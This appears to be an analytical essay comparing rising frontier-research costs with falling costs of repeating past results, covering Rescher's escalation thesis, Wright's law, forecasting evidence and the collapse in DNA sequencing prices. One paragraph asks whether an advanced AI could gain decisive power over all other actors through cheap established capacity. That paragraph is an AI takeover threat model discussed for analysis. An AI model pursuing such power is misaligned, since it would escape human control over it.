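# The Rising Cost of Frontier Experiments and the Falling Cost of Repeating Past Ones

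## What are the two costs, and why compare them?

In experimental science, and in technology generally, two costs tend to move in opposite directions. Frontier cost is the cost of reaching a result or a level of performance that nobody has reached before. It usually rises, because each new experiment in a field has to reach a higher energy, a lower temperature or a finer measurement than anyone has yet managed. Repeat cost, which usually falls over time, is the cost of reaching, at a later date, a result that somebody first reached at an earlier frontier.

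The electroscope is a small example. Inside it, a light metal leaf or fibre moves when charged. Radiation makes the air around the leaf conduct, so the charge leaks away, and the speed of the leak indicates how radioactive a sample is. *Electroscopes*, a short history from Oak Ridge Associated Universities, credits the gold-leaf type to Abraham Bennet in 1787 and notes that the instrument played a significant part in radiation measurement in the decades after X-rays were discovered in 1895.

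One variety, the emanation electroscope, measured how fast the radioactive gas from thorium loses its activity. In *Scientific Research and Scholarship*, the physicist Gerald Holton (1962) traced its move from research to teaching. It was new around 1900, and for some years only research laboratories seem to have used it. Graduate students were learning on it by the mid-1930s, and college students by 1949. By about 1960, research laboratories had long since retired theirs, and a cheap commercial model had begun to reach high schools.

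Holton told the story to complain that science teaching took half a century to pass on a simple device. In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1996) quoted the same passage to show instead that researchers at the frontier have little use for an instrument that only repeats what it did before.

Holton gave dates but no prices, so the story shows the direction of the change better than its size or speed. Some of those sixty years had nothing to do with cost. In the same essay, Holton found that a standard physics textbook gave special relativity about a page in 1928, twelve pages in 1934 and a thirty-page chapter in 1942. A chapter on relativity needs no apparatus, and physicists had added little to the theory since well before 1928. Schools and colleges were slow to change what they taught, so a high school might have been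 able to afford an electroscope long before it taught with one. Some old instruments also stayed in use in research. ORAU's *Robley Evans' Lauritsen Electroscope (1940s)* describes a different, portable design from 1937 that one researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory still used in the 1970s, after better instruments had become available.

### Programme, first success, copy and price

The cost of a machine can mean at least four things, and comparisons between old and new machines often switch between them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory spends $100 million over ten years to build the first machine of some kind. This is the cost of the whole programme. The laboratory tries several designs, and most of them fail. The machine that finally works took $12 million of the total to build, which is the cost of the first success. Ten years later, a workshop can make the same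 machine for $3 million, which is the unit cost of a later copy, and a company sells it for a market price of $5 million.

Frontier cost is the $100 million. It includes the failed designs, because without them nobody would have known which design to build. Repeat cost is $3 million for someone who can make the machine and $5 million for someone who has to buy it, plus the cost of running it and getting the result. It excludes the cost of the search, including the years spent on the wrong material and the salaries of people who were working on something that turned out to be impossible.

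This omission can account for most of the difference. A fall from $100 million to $3 million is a factor of about 33. Leaving out the search accounts for a factor of about eight (100 divided by 12), and cheaper manufacture for a factor of four (12 divided by 3). The saving on search is available the day after the first success to anyone who can find out what worked and has the skill to do it. Cheaper manufacture takes years and depends on things like the learning curve, the observed fall in unit cost as the total number of units ever made grows. So a claim that a technology "became thirty times cheaper" could describe a great improvement in production or hardly any, depending on whether the starting figure includes the search.

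Unlike the invented programme, most real ones produce many results, and there is no single correct way to divide the cost among them. Prices can also be much higher or lower than costs. Holton sketched a representative American physicist of about 1960 who shared with a senior colleague a grant of perhaps $46,000 over two years, about half of it for equipment. When necessary, this physicist could travel to one of seven large government-sponsored laboratories. One of them, Brookhaven, had a budget of $18.7 million and reserved about half the time on its main accelerators for visiting groups. The visitor's own spending is a poor guide to what the experiment cost, because the government had paid for the machine.

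A price can also be far higher than the cost of making one more copy. Scientific American's *Science for All* describes scientists and teachers who use 3-D printers and shared designs to build their own laboratory equipment at what it calls remarkably low cost. The catalogue price of a comparable instrument may have to cover design work, sales, support and profit as well. Someone who downloads the design avoids some of those expenses but spends their own hours on assembly and calibration, and an accurate repeat cost would include those hours.

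The cheapest way to repeat an old result is usually to use equipment that somebody else owns. Established capacity is the equipment, factories, services and data that already exist and that people can buy or rent at ordinary prices. The commercial electroscope of 1960 was established capacity because a school could order one without employing anybody who knew how to build it. Things that cost their users little are often available to anyone, but Brookhaven's accelerator was an exception. Visitors paid little to use it, but access went to research groups and was not for sale, so an actor without the right affiliation could not use it. It was therefore not established capacity.

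### Technological escalation

The reasons repeat costs fall are fairly easy to accept, but the claim that frontier costs must keep rising needs more of an argument. Rescher gave the fullest one in *Scientific Progress* (1978), a book on the economics of research in natural science. He argued that each further advance in natural science needs more powerful and more expensive equipment. He restated the argument in the 1996 article, where he called this pattern technological escalation.

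The argument starts from the premise that natural science depends on data, which come only from interacting with nature. Rescher pictures the possible conditions for this interaction as a space whose axes are physical quantities such as temperature, pressure, particle velocity and field strength. Humans live in a small region of that space, near room temperature and ordinary pressure, and evolution has fitted their senses and minds to it. Science began there because observation was easy and cheap. Once people had found what they could with their unaided senses, they needed instruments to create conditions further from everyday ones and observe new phenomena.

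On this account, instruments come in levels, each performing roughly ten times better than the one before. Each level opens a new region of the space. Researchers work through that region until its major findings run out, which Rescher calls discovery saturation, and then they have to move up a level. Each move is harder and costs more than the last because the new region lies further from everyday conditions. Rescher also holds that every further step towards a physical limit, such as absolute zero or the speed of light, is exponentially more difficult.

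Particle accelerators are the standard illustration. Holton found that the highest energy available to physicists had risen about tenfold every five years, from roughly 500 million electron volts in 1948 to 5,000 million in 1953. Brookhaven's new machine reached 33,000 million in 1960. A proton travels at about 98.7 per cent of the speed of light at the 1953 energy and about 99.96 per cent at the 1960 energy, so a gain of little more than one percentage point took over six times the energy. Physicists wanted energy rather than speed, and energy has no such ceiling, so the speed limit matters less to the argument than Rescher's wording suggests. Rescher's *Epistemology* (2003), which repeats the argument, cites the physicist Alvin Weinberg's 1961 forecast that the planned Stanford linear accelerator would cost $100 million and that high-energy physics would cost $400 million a year by 1970.

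If every level costs *r* times as much as the one below it, the level *n* steps up costs *rⁿ* times as much as the starting level. With *r* equal to 3, the level five steps up costs 243 times as much. Steady progress through the levels therefore takes exponentially growing spending, and the number of levels reached grows only with the logarithm of the money spent. Rescher's 1978 book proposes a law of logarithmic returns of this kind for science as a whole. Under such a law, if spending stayed flat, the 90 years from year 10 to year 100 would bring only as many major findings as the nine years from year 1 to year 10.

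None of this implies that science runs out of things to find. Rescher's *Priceless Knowledge?* argues that the obstacle to perfecting natural science is what people can afford, not a theoretical limit. On this view, the falling cost of old equipment does not help much. A manufacturer who makes the same product for thirty years learns to make it better and more cheaply. A frontier researcher, apart from checking other people's results, is in Rescher's words "simply never called on to keep doing what was done before", and so misses the savings that come with repetition.

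The claim that research brings falling returns has reasonable support. In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (2001), Wagner-Döbler tested the principle on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, counting the people at work as the investment and the first-rate contributors as the return. The logarithmic law fitted except in the early phases of each discipline, when returns followed something closer to a square root. Under a square-root law, doubling the return takes four times the effort, which is a much milder penalty. The ratio of investment to return also fluctuated considerably over time. For more recent decades, Clancy reviewed evidence on computer chips, agriculture, health and whole economies in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* He found considerable agreement that, measured in a particular way, constant research effort does not produce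 constant progress.

The equipment explanation is less well supported. Wagner-Döbler found no difference between physics and mathematics, even though nineteenth-century mathematicians needed hardly any apparatus. If returns fall in much the same way without it, the need for bigger apparatus cannot be the whole reason they fall, though it may still be the reason in particle physics. Research can also get harder because the easier problems have been solved, or because newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and counts of researchers do not separate these causes from the price of machines.

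In Holton's history of accelerators, energies rose through a series of new designs rather than through ever larger versions of one machine. The cyclotron of 1932 overtook the first accelerators, then levelled off because particles near the speed of light gain mass and fall out of step with a fixed-frequency machine. The betatron, which worked on a different principle, went on to higher energies from 1940, and other designs followed. A new design can change what a given energy costs, so the factor *r* is not fixed, and a good idea can lower it. Holton also thought that part of the drive was psychological, since original researchers are unlikely to spend their creative energy on a 30 per cent improvement when they could go for a factor of three, five or ten. If he is right, frontier costs rise partly because ambitious people choose to attempt more expensive experiments once someone will pay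 for them.

In a note to *Epistemology*, Rescher conceded that the argument also assumes a finite number of physical quantities worth exploring. If the number were unlimited, researchers "could always move on to the inexpensive exploitation of virgin territory", and costs would not have to rise. I think the argument depends most on this assumption, which is hard to test because nobody can list the quantities that nobody has yet thought to measure.

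The comparison matters for artificial intelligence because people disagree about what intelligence alone can achieve. Sceptics point out that even an AI far more capable than any human scientist would have to run experiments, and that thinking cannot replace the money, machinery and time that frontier experiments take. If so, rising frontier costs would limit how quickly such a system could gain decisive power, meaning an advantage large enough for one actor to prevail over all others combined. The reply is that the AI might not need frontier experiments, because it could work with established capacity at repeat costs that have already fallen. Rescher's thesis supports the sceptics, since it holds that frontier costs rise, and discovery saturation, if it holds, also makes it less likely that old equipment will reveal much that is new. But the thesis concerns discovery, and an actor can also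 gain power by using other people's old discoveries on a large scale. How much power an actor could gain this way depends on how far repeat costs fall and on what the cheap equipment can do.

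## Why does repeating an old result get cheaper?

The best-known pattern in repeat costs comes from aircraft factories. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright published an analysis of what aeroplanes cost to build. He argued that the labour needed per aeroplane falls by a constant percentage, about 20 per cent, each time a plant doubles the number it has made. Military planners had been working with a similar idea for at least a decade, according to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, and Wright avoided calling his result a learning curve. He put forward three explanations for it. Later researchers found the same pattern in many other products and named it Wright's law:

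c(x) = c₁ · x^(−b)

Here x is the total number of units ever made, c(x) is the cost of a unit at that point, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). For a learning rate of 20 per cent, 2^(−b) equals 0.8, so b is about 0.32.

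If the first unit costs $1,000 and the unit cost falls 20% with each doubling of total production, the second unit costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. The 1,024th, ten doublings after the first, costs about $107. Savings come quickly at first because the early doublings need few units. The cost reaches $100 at about the 1,280th unit and $10 at about the 1.6 millionth.

*An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* explains that Wright's own claim was about the average labour cost of all the aeroplanes built so far, not the cost of the latest one. If the average follows the formula above, the total cost is c₁·x^(1−b), and the latest unit costs about (1−b) times the average, or 68 per cent of it when b is 0.32. The learning rate is the same either way, but anyone who mistakes the average for the cost of the next unit will overestimate that cost by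 almost half. This matters in practice because analysts in defence and many other industries routinely use learning curves to estimate manufacturing costs (Ahern and Ritschel, 2025).

### Why the fall depends on demand

Wright's law contains no dates. To turn it into a yearly fall in cost, one has to know how fast cumulative production grows. Suppose it grows exponentially at rate r, so that x = x₀·e^(rt) after t years. Then

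c = c₁ · x₀^(−b) · e^(−brt)

and the cost falls at rate b·r. (These are continuous rates, so 0.10 means roughly 10 per cent a year.) With b at 0.32, a product whose cumulative output grows at 30 per cent a year gets about 10 per cent cheaper each year. If output grows at 5 per cent, the yearly fall is only 1.6 per cent.

When sales are steady, costs fall more slowly each year. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, its cumulative output after t years is growing at a rate of 1/t, so its costs are falling at a rate of b/t. With b = 0.32, that is 3.2 per cent a year after ten years and 0.8 per cent after forty.

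If production stops, some of the savings disappear. In *Profit from the Learning Curve*, Hirschmann (1964) described how labour per aeroplane jumped when an aircraft plant restarted assembly after a halt long enough for people to forget their skills, then fell quickly towards its earlier trend. When the plant introduced a new model, the learning curve essentially started again from the top.

Many frontier machines are one of a kind, so cumulative production stays at one and Wright's law predicts no fall in the cost of the whole machine. Any fall in the cost of repeating the experiment has to come from the machine's pumps, magnets, detectors and computers, which other people keep buying for other purposes.

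### How steadily costs fall

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with five rival formulas. They collected yearly cost and production data for 62 technologies, covering 10 to 39 years each. To test each formula, they fitted it to the data from before a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened afterwards.

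Wright's law gave the best forecasts. A generalised version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production, forecast almost as well. A third formula, based only on annual output, was included to test whether economies of scale alone could explain the fall in costs. Its forecasts were slightly worse at short horizons, and Nagy and colleagues inferred that both scale and accumulated experience matter. A formula that combined experience with a time trend fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

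Wright's and Moore's laws nearly tied for a reason Sahal had pointed out in 1979. In almost every case, cumulative production grew roughly exponentially. If its growth rate r is constant, then b·r, the rate at which cost falls, is constant too, and a fall driven by production looks exactly like one driven by time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, confirmed this relationship on 51 products. They also cited cases that fit Wright's law badly, including technologies that improved significantly before anyone had produced much of them.

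Forecasts based on such trends become less certain the further ahead they go. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five (0.4 to 11 cents).

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why the errors grow. In their model, cost changes each year by an average percentage plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. If a forecaster estimates the average from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

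τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate over time, and the second from an initial error in estimating the trend, which compounds. With m equal to 5, the sum is 10 at five years and 100 at twenty, when the trend error accounts for 80. Using 16 yearly changes (m equal to 16) lowers the twenty-year sum to 45.

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to twenty years ahead. The forecast errors followed the predicted pattern over time, but were about twice as large as expected until the model allowed for runs of good and bad years. Costs fell by an average of about 2 per cent a year for milk, 10 per cent for solar modules and 39 per cent for transistors, and faster still for DNA sequencing. The technologies that improved fastest were also the most erratic. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that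 the price of solar modules would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

Evidence is mixed on whether such forecasts tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond found that progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 comparison on six energy technologies in which every method, including expert judgement, underestimated how fast costs would fall.

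The selection of technologies is a more serious limitation. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten consecutive years of production figures, which exist only for things that people kept making. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and set aside the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. Their tests therefore give good reason to expect an established fall in cost to continue for a while, but much weaker reason to expect the cost of an arbitrary old result to start falling.

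### Experience or the passage of time?

Even when costs fall as cumulative production rises, production might not be the cause. In Clancy's example, the price of an energy technology falls by 20 per cent every two years for reasons unrelated to production, and each price cut attracts enough new buyers to double cumulative output. The industry shows a perfect learning curve with a 20 per cent learning rate, although nobody has learned anything from making the product. A government could not bring the price down by buying more of it.

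Usually both things happen at once, which can make learning look faster than it is, as a model by the economist William Nordhaus shows. Suppose outside progress cuts costs by 5 per cent a year and the true value of b is 0.2. Suppose also that a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by 1 per cent, and that demand grows by another 5 per cent a year for other reasons. In the model, cost then falls by 7.5 per cent a year and cumulative output grows by 12.5 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a b of 0.6 and a learning rate of 34 per cent, although the true learning rate is 13 per cent.

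Separating the two effects requires a period when people bought things without much regard to price and output did not simply grow exponentially. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War, when the needs of the battlefield largely determined orders. In 1940 the official criteria for placing contracts included price, but by March 1942 a new list put speed of delivery first and left price out.

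Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and output peaked at 400 a month that September. By the following spring output had dropped sharply, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling more or less continuously. One would expect this if accumulated experience matters more than the current rate of output.

The study used three datasets. The first tracked monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, mostly aircraft. The second had an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products. The third had contract price indices for ten branches and groupings of the War Department. For each dataset, the researchers estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with growing experience and how much happened at a constant monthly rate regardless of experience.

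| Data | Learning rate, with the time trend included | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, War Department | 7% | 54% |

When the researchers left out the time trend and compared the level of labour hours with experience, the first set gave a learning rate of 20 per cent, the same as Wright's. The lower rates in the table suggest that ordinary learning curves overstate the effect of production by including some improvements that would have happened anyway. The researchers concluded that experience and outside progress contributed about equally.

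"Roughly equal" is about as precise as the evidence allows. The researchers had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the war, and other plausible estimates raise the time trend's share to as much as 70 per cent. They had no product-level figures for research spending. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappeared when they allowed each branch its own time trend. The labour figures, which show the strongest learning, leave out the cost of machinery. An earlier study of wartime cargo ships attributed most of the rise in labour productivity to extra equipment.

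There is also evidence that learning in particular factories did not make the whole economy more efficient. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together, fell by 3.7 per cent a year across American manufacturing from 1941 to 1944. A plant can build each bomber in fewer hours even while the sector as a whole produces less from the same labour and capital.

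The wartime results are mildly encouraging for repeat costs. If a large part of the fall comes from progress elsewhere, an old machine can become cheaper to build even when nobody has been building it, though its cost will fall more slowly than that of a product with a growing market.

### What makes the cost fall

Practice is the most obvious cause. Psychologists have found similar learning curves for individuals rolling cigars or reading inverted text, and in controlled experiments there is little doubt that practice causes the improvement. In a factory, managers also learn how to arrange the work, and workers pass on what they learn. One study of a car plant traced how learning spread from one shift to another.

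Scale can lower costs separately from practice, although the two usually grow together. A large plant spreads its fixed costs over more units and can justify specialised machines. Nagy and colleagues found that annual output alone predicts costs fairly well. In the wartime data, however, Lafond and colleagues found that monthly output made almost no difference once they accounted for experience and time. The effect of scale probably varies a good deal between industries.

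Cost reductions that seem from a learning curve to come from practice often come from redesign. In a study of the chemical industry, costs fell most closely in line with production for products whose manufacturing process the company had run research projects to improve. Companies have more reason to pay for such research when they expect to make a lot of a product, so high output leads to research, which lowers costs. Complicated designs tend to improve more slowly because changing one part means changing others to fit.

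Better components from other industries can make an instrument cheaper without any effort by its makers, but this saving runs out. An instrument might contain $50,000 of electronics and $50,000 of precision machining. If only the electronics fall in price, by the 36 per cent a year that Farmer and Lafond found on average for computer memory, they will cost less than $600 after ten years. The machining will still cost $50,000, so further progress in electronics will barely reduce the total.

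Competition lowers the price more directly than it lowers the cost. When a second company starts selling the same thing, the first can no longer charge a large margin, and the price moves towards the cost of production. Buyers get this saving once, and after that prices can keep falling only if costs do.

Repeating an old result also gets cheaper once the equipment has paid for itself. Suppose a company buys a $10 million machine and expects 5,000 runs from it over five years. To break even, it has to charge $2,500 a run, with $2,000 going towards the machine and $500 towards labour and materials. If the machine still works in the sixth year, the company can make a profit at any price above $500. The price can then fall to about a fifth of what it was, even though nobody has found a cheaper way to produce the result. The low price lasts until the machine wears out and the company has to decide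 whether to buy another.

Finally, someone who repeats a result knows that it can be done and usually knows roughly how. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) measured how much this knowledge saves a company. Across 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, legally imitating a product cost on average about 65 per cent as much as introducing the original and took about 70 per cent as long (summarised in Mansfield, 1984, *R&D and Innovation*).

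A saving of 35 per cent is surprisingly small, given how much of a research programme goes on ideas that fail. This is partly because Mansfield counted everything needed to bring a product to market, from applied research and prototypes to factories and the start of marketing, and an imitator still has to build a factory. The saving varied considerably between products, and the share of the original cost spent on research explained part of the variation. Imitation can save more where most of the original cost was research.

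The sample also includes only products that reached the market, so the cost of the originals leaves out projects that came to nothing. The cost of a frontier scientific programme has to include its failures, so the saving from knowing what works could be much larger than 35 per cent. But the imitators were companies with their own engineers and factories, and an outsider starting from nothing would probably need to spend more.

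Patents did less to stop imitation than their reputation suggests. Companies estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20 per cent for 23 of 33 products, but at least doubled it for six. Competitors imitated about 60 per cent of the patented products within four years.

Practice, redesign and better components can keep lowering costs for decades, but competition, paid-off equipment and the knowledge that something is possible mostly lower them once. That single drop can be large, and a forecast that includes it in a yearly rate of decline will be too optimistic.

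### How far a smaller budget lags behind

If we know how fast frontier costs rise and how fast repeat costs fall, we can estimate the lag between a result's first appearance at the frontier and the date when someone with a given smaller budget can repeat it.

Let F be what the frontier costs today, and suppose that this cost grows at rate g. A result that first appeared L years ago then cost F·e^(−gL). If repeat costs fall at rate λ, repeating it today costs a further factor of e^(−λL) less, which makes F·e^(−(g+λ)L). A budget B can just afford the result when this equals B, so

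L = ln(F/B) / (g + λ)

Suppose frontier spending doubles every year and repeat costs halve every year. Both rates are then ln 2, or about 0.69. For a budget of one thousandth of the frontier, dividing ln(1,000), or 6.9, by the sum of the rates, 1.39, gives a lag of about five years. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the budget, even a large change in budget changes it modestly. A budget ten times larger would shorten the lag by only 1.7 years, and a budget of one millionth of the frontier would have a lag of about ten years.

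If the smaller budget never grows, ln(F/B) rises by g each year as F increases, so the lag grows by g/(g+λ) years per calendar year. The newest result that the budget can repeat moves forward by the remaining λ/(g+λ) years, which is half a year in the example. A laboratory that can repeat five-year-old results today will be able to repeat today's frontier results in ten years, when they are ten years old. It will be able to repeat newer results than it can now, but its lag will have grown from five years to ten.

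If the smaller budget grows as fast as frontier spending, the lag stays constant. The table shows what happens under other, hypothetical rates to a budget that starts at one thousandth of frontier spending and stays fixed.

| Growth of frontier cost (g) | Fall in repeat cost (λ) | Starting lag | Years of past frontier gained per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 5 years | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 11.5 years | 0.17 |
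| 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.5 years | 0.83 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 35 years | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 69 years | 0 |

A short lag does not by itself mean that repeat costs are falling quickly. Two cases have the same lag of 11.5 years. Where g is 0.50, the lag is short mainly because the frontier was cheap not long ago. Repeating the old result still costs about a third of what it cost at first, and the budget falls behind by another ten months every year. Where λ is 0.50, repeating the old result has become over 300 times cheaper, and the budget is almost keeping pace.

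A one-time drop in cost shortens the lag by a fixed amount. If knowing what works immediately cuts the cost to a fraction k of the original, F/B in the formula becomes k·F/B. In the doubling-and-halving example, Mansfield's average of 65 per cent (k = 0.65) shortens the lag by less than four months. Leaving out the search in the previous section's hypothetical programme cut the cost to about an eighth, which would shorten the lag by a year and a half.

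The formula assumes that both rates stay constant and that the result can be repeated at any scale of spending. The second assumption is often false, since nobody can build a thousandth of an accelerator, for example. The formula's answers also become less reliable as the lag gets longer. When a cost forecast is based on five yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives an expected squared error ten times larger at twenty years than at five.

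A group with a smaller budget also has little control over λ, the rate at which costs fall. If outside progress lowers costs at rate a, and experience adds b·r, then λ = a + b·r. Here r is the growth rate of the equipment's cumulative output, which depends on how much everyone else is buying. In a field where g is 0.10, a is 0.05 and b is 0.32, a group with one thousandth of the frontier budget is about 28 years behind if cumulative output grows by 30 per cent a year. If the equipment never finds a wider market and r stays close to zero, the group is 46 years behind.

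## How did DNA sequencers and lasers become routine tools?

Groups with small budgets benefit when many other people buy the equipment they need, and few laboratory instruments have found new users as quickly as DNA sequencers. A sequencer reads the order of the four chemical bases in DNA. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases. The international Human Genome Project, the first project to read the whole sequence, ran from 1990 to 2003, and people usually put its cost at $3 billion. In October 2026 a manufacturer advertised sequencing a genome for $60. The cost has fallen enormously, but by less than these figures suggest, because the $3 billion covers a whole research programme and the $60 probably covers little more than the supplies for a run.

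### The price of the first genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) puts American spending on the Human Genome Project at about $2.7 billion. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, say this sum is in 1991 dollars. The money paid for sequencing, genetic maps, new technology, work on the genomes of other organisms and bioethics research. The yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget*, which are not adjusted for inflation, add up to about $3.7 billion for 1990 to 2003. Inflation explains more than half of the difference between the two totals.

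NHGRI estimates that the first reference sequence of the human genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The draft took fifteen months and about $300 million, and finishing it took another $150 million. Most of the rest went on mapping, though nobody can say exactly how much that cost. By 2003 the sequencing centres could have produced a second reference sequence for about $50 million.

Even before the centres adopted a new method of sequencing, a copy was about fifty times cheaper than the original programme. Leaving out the costs of the wider programme accounts for a factor of roughly three to five. The remaining factor of 10 to 20 came from already having the maps and from several years of improvements to the machines and how the centres ran them.

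### Twenty years of official figures

NHGRI began collecting regular cost reports from the centres it funded in 2001. The centres reported what they spent to produce a million bases of raw sequence, and the institute converted this into a cost per genome:

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

Coverage is the average number of times the machine reads each base. Machines that produce shorter fragments need more of it, because short fragments are harder to place. NHGRI assumed sixfold coverage for the original machines and thirtyfold for most of their successors.

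| Date | Cost per million bases | Coverage | Cost per genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $5,292 | 6 | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | $397 | 6 | $7.1 million |
| January 2008 | $102 | 10 | $3.1 million |
| April 2008 | $15 | 30 | $1.4 million |
| October 2011 | $0.09 | 30 | $7,743 |
| October 2015 | $0.014 | 30 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | $0.006 | 30 | $562 |

The cost per genome fell by about 35 per cent a year until October 2007, by 82 per cent a year over the next four years, and by about 22 per cent a year after that. It first dropped below $1 million in July 2008, about eight years after the first draft of June 2000, and below $1,000 in November 2019, about nineteen years after the draft.

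For much of this period, nobody was paying these sums for a human genome. The centres mostly sequenced other organisms, such as the chicken and the honeybee, until 2009, when human projects became the majority of their output. Sequencing a whole large genome could also cost more than the official figure. The project to sequence the dog genome, which is similar in size to the human one, cost about $30 million in total and published its results in 2005. The official figure for October of that year was $13.8 million.

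### A new method in 2008

Until late 2007, the official figures came from machines that used Sanger sequencing. In this method, a chemist makes many copies of a DNA fragment. Each copy stops growing at a random point, where it picks up a coloured dye that identifies its last base. The machine sorts the copies by length in a thin glass tube and reads the colours in order. Each tube handles one fragment at a time, and the machine reads 500 to 600 bases of it.

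Second-generation sequencers fix millions of DNA fragments to a surface and read them all at once. In the most successful version, the machine adds one base to every fragment, photographs the surface to record the colour at each spot, and repeats the cycle. Each fragment yields only 75 to 150 bases, but one camera and one batch of chemicals serve all the fragments.

Wetterstrand and LoTempio's tables can be used to check whether practice could explain the sharp fall in sequencing costs after October 2007. Between September 2001 and October 2007, the centres' cumulative output grew about 35-fold and the cost per million bases fell 13-fold, or about 40 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. In the next three months, cumulative output grew by only 17 per cent. At the earlier rate, the cost would have fallen by about 10 per cent, but it fell by 74 per cent. By April 2008, it was 96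 per cent below its October level, compared with the 34 per cent expected at the earlier rate.

Extra money does not explain the break either. The centres' combined budget was about $123 million in both 2007 and 2008, yet they produced eleven times as much sequence between January and April 2008 as they had between July and October 2007. From October to April the cost of a base fell 26-fold, but the cost of a genome fell only about fivefold because the shorter fragments needed five times the coverage.

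With the new machines, the cost of sequencing fell by about 40 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output from April 2008 until late 2011, counting only the sequence produced after October 2007. It had fallen at much the same rate with the old machines. This is weak evidence that practice was the cause, because cheaper sequencing also raises output, as in Clancy's example. With a fixed budget and steadily falling costs, the measured learning rate would eventually be 50 per cent even without any learning.

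The official cost of sequencing a genome next fell sharply in 2015, from $4,211 in April to $1,363 in July, mainly because of scale. Illumina, the leading manufacturer, had begun selling its HiSeq X machines in sets of ten. Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that the chemistry hardly changed and that the gain came from running many instruments in parallel.

None of these figures includes the cost of inventing the machines. NHGRI ran a separate programme to develop technology for a $1,000 genome. The official series excludes development work, quality control and most data analysis, so it records only part of the cost of repeat sequencing.

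### What a $60 genome leaves out

In March 2026 Roche announced a price of $2,400 for a four-hour run on its new sequencer. A run yields 16 genomes at thirtyfold coverage, so each genome costs $150. *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026), a post on the genomics blog Omics! Omics!, compared this with a promised $100 from Element, another manufacturer, and $80 from Ultima Genomics. Ultima Genomics' *Omics at scale* also gives the $80 price. On 20 October Ultima Genomics (2026) announced an upgrade that doubles output and cuts the price to $60.

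These prices and the official figures are calculated differently, so they would differ even if nothing had become cheaper. The ninefold drop from one to the other over four years is therefore not a reliable measure of how far the cost fell. The official figures include labour, overheads and the sequencing machine, with the machine's price spread over three years. Manufacturers' headline prices assume large-scale use and typically exclude sample preparation, storage and interpretation, according to *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics*.

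The machine's price matters most to users who sequence few genomes. The largest model in Ultima's current range starts at $1.25 million, according to BriefGlance's *Ultima Genomics Doubles Sequencing Output with UG200 Series Launch*. When Ultima Genomics (2026) launched the range in February, it said this model could sequence over 60,000 genomes a year and that smaller configurations started at $850,000. Spreading $1.25 million over three years, the period NHGRI uses, gives the following costs for the machine alone.

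| Genomes sequenced per year | Machine cost per genome |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | $7 |
| 5,000 | $83 |
| 500 | $833 |

Five thousand is already a lot. Omics! Omics!'s *ASHG Notebook* (2026) reports that a group at Radboud University in the Netherlands, which has long tested new equipment for diagnosing rare diseases, sequences about that many a year. Someone who wants a single genome would do better to pay a company that already owns a sequencer. Human Longevity (2026) offered the public a clinical-grade genome for $599 in August, which is ten times Ultima's figure but still a price many households could afford.

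Roche's $2,400 price is based on using each sensor chip, which reads the DNA, 20 times, with cleaning between runs. Roche has not said what a chip costs. At a hypothetical $10,000, the chip would account for $500 of the cost of each run. If it failed after ten runs, that would rise to $1,000, adding about $31 per genome. Early failures were rare in Roche's own data, but Omics! Omics! noted that the company had not said whether it or the customer would pay for them. Preparing the samples takes about nine hours, more than twice as long as the run.

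The price also depends on quality. Roche's $150 covers reading both strands of the DNA, which catches errors. One analyst calculated that reading a single strand would cost $30. Illumina (2025) objected that Ultima left out 4.2 per cent of the genome when it measured the accuracy of its previous machine. Illumina is a competitor and did the analysis itself, but the omission would matter to a doctor looking for a mutation in the missing part. In cancer medicine, laboratories may read a genome 90 times over, which is three times as much sequencing as the standard price covers.

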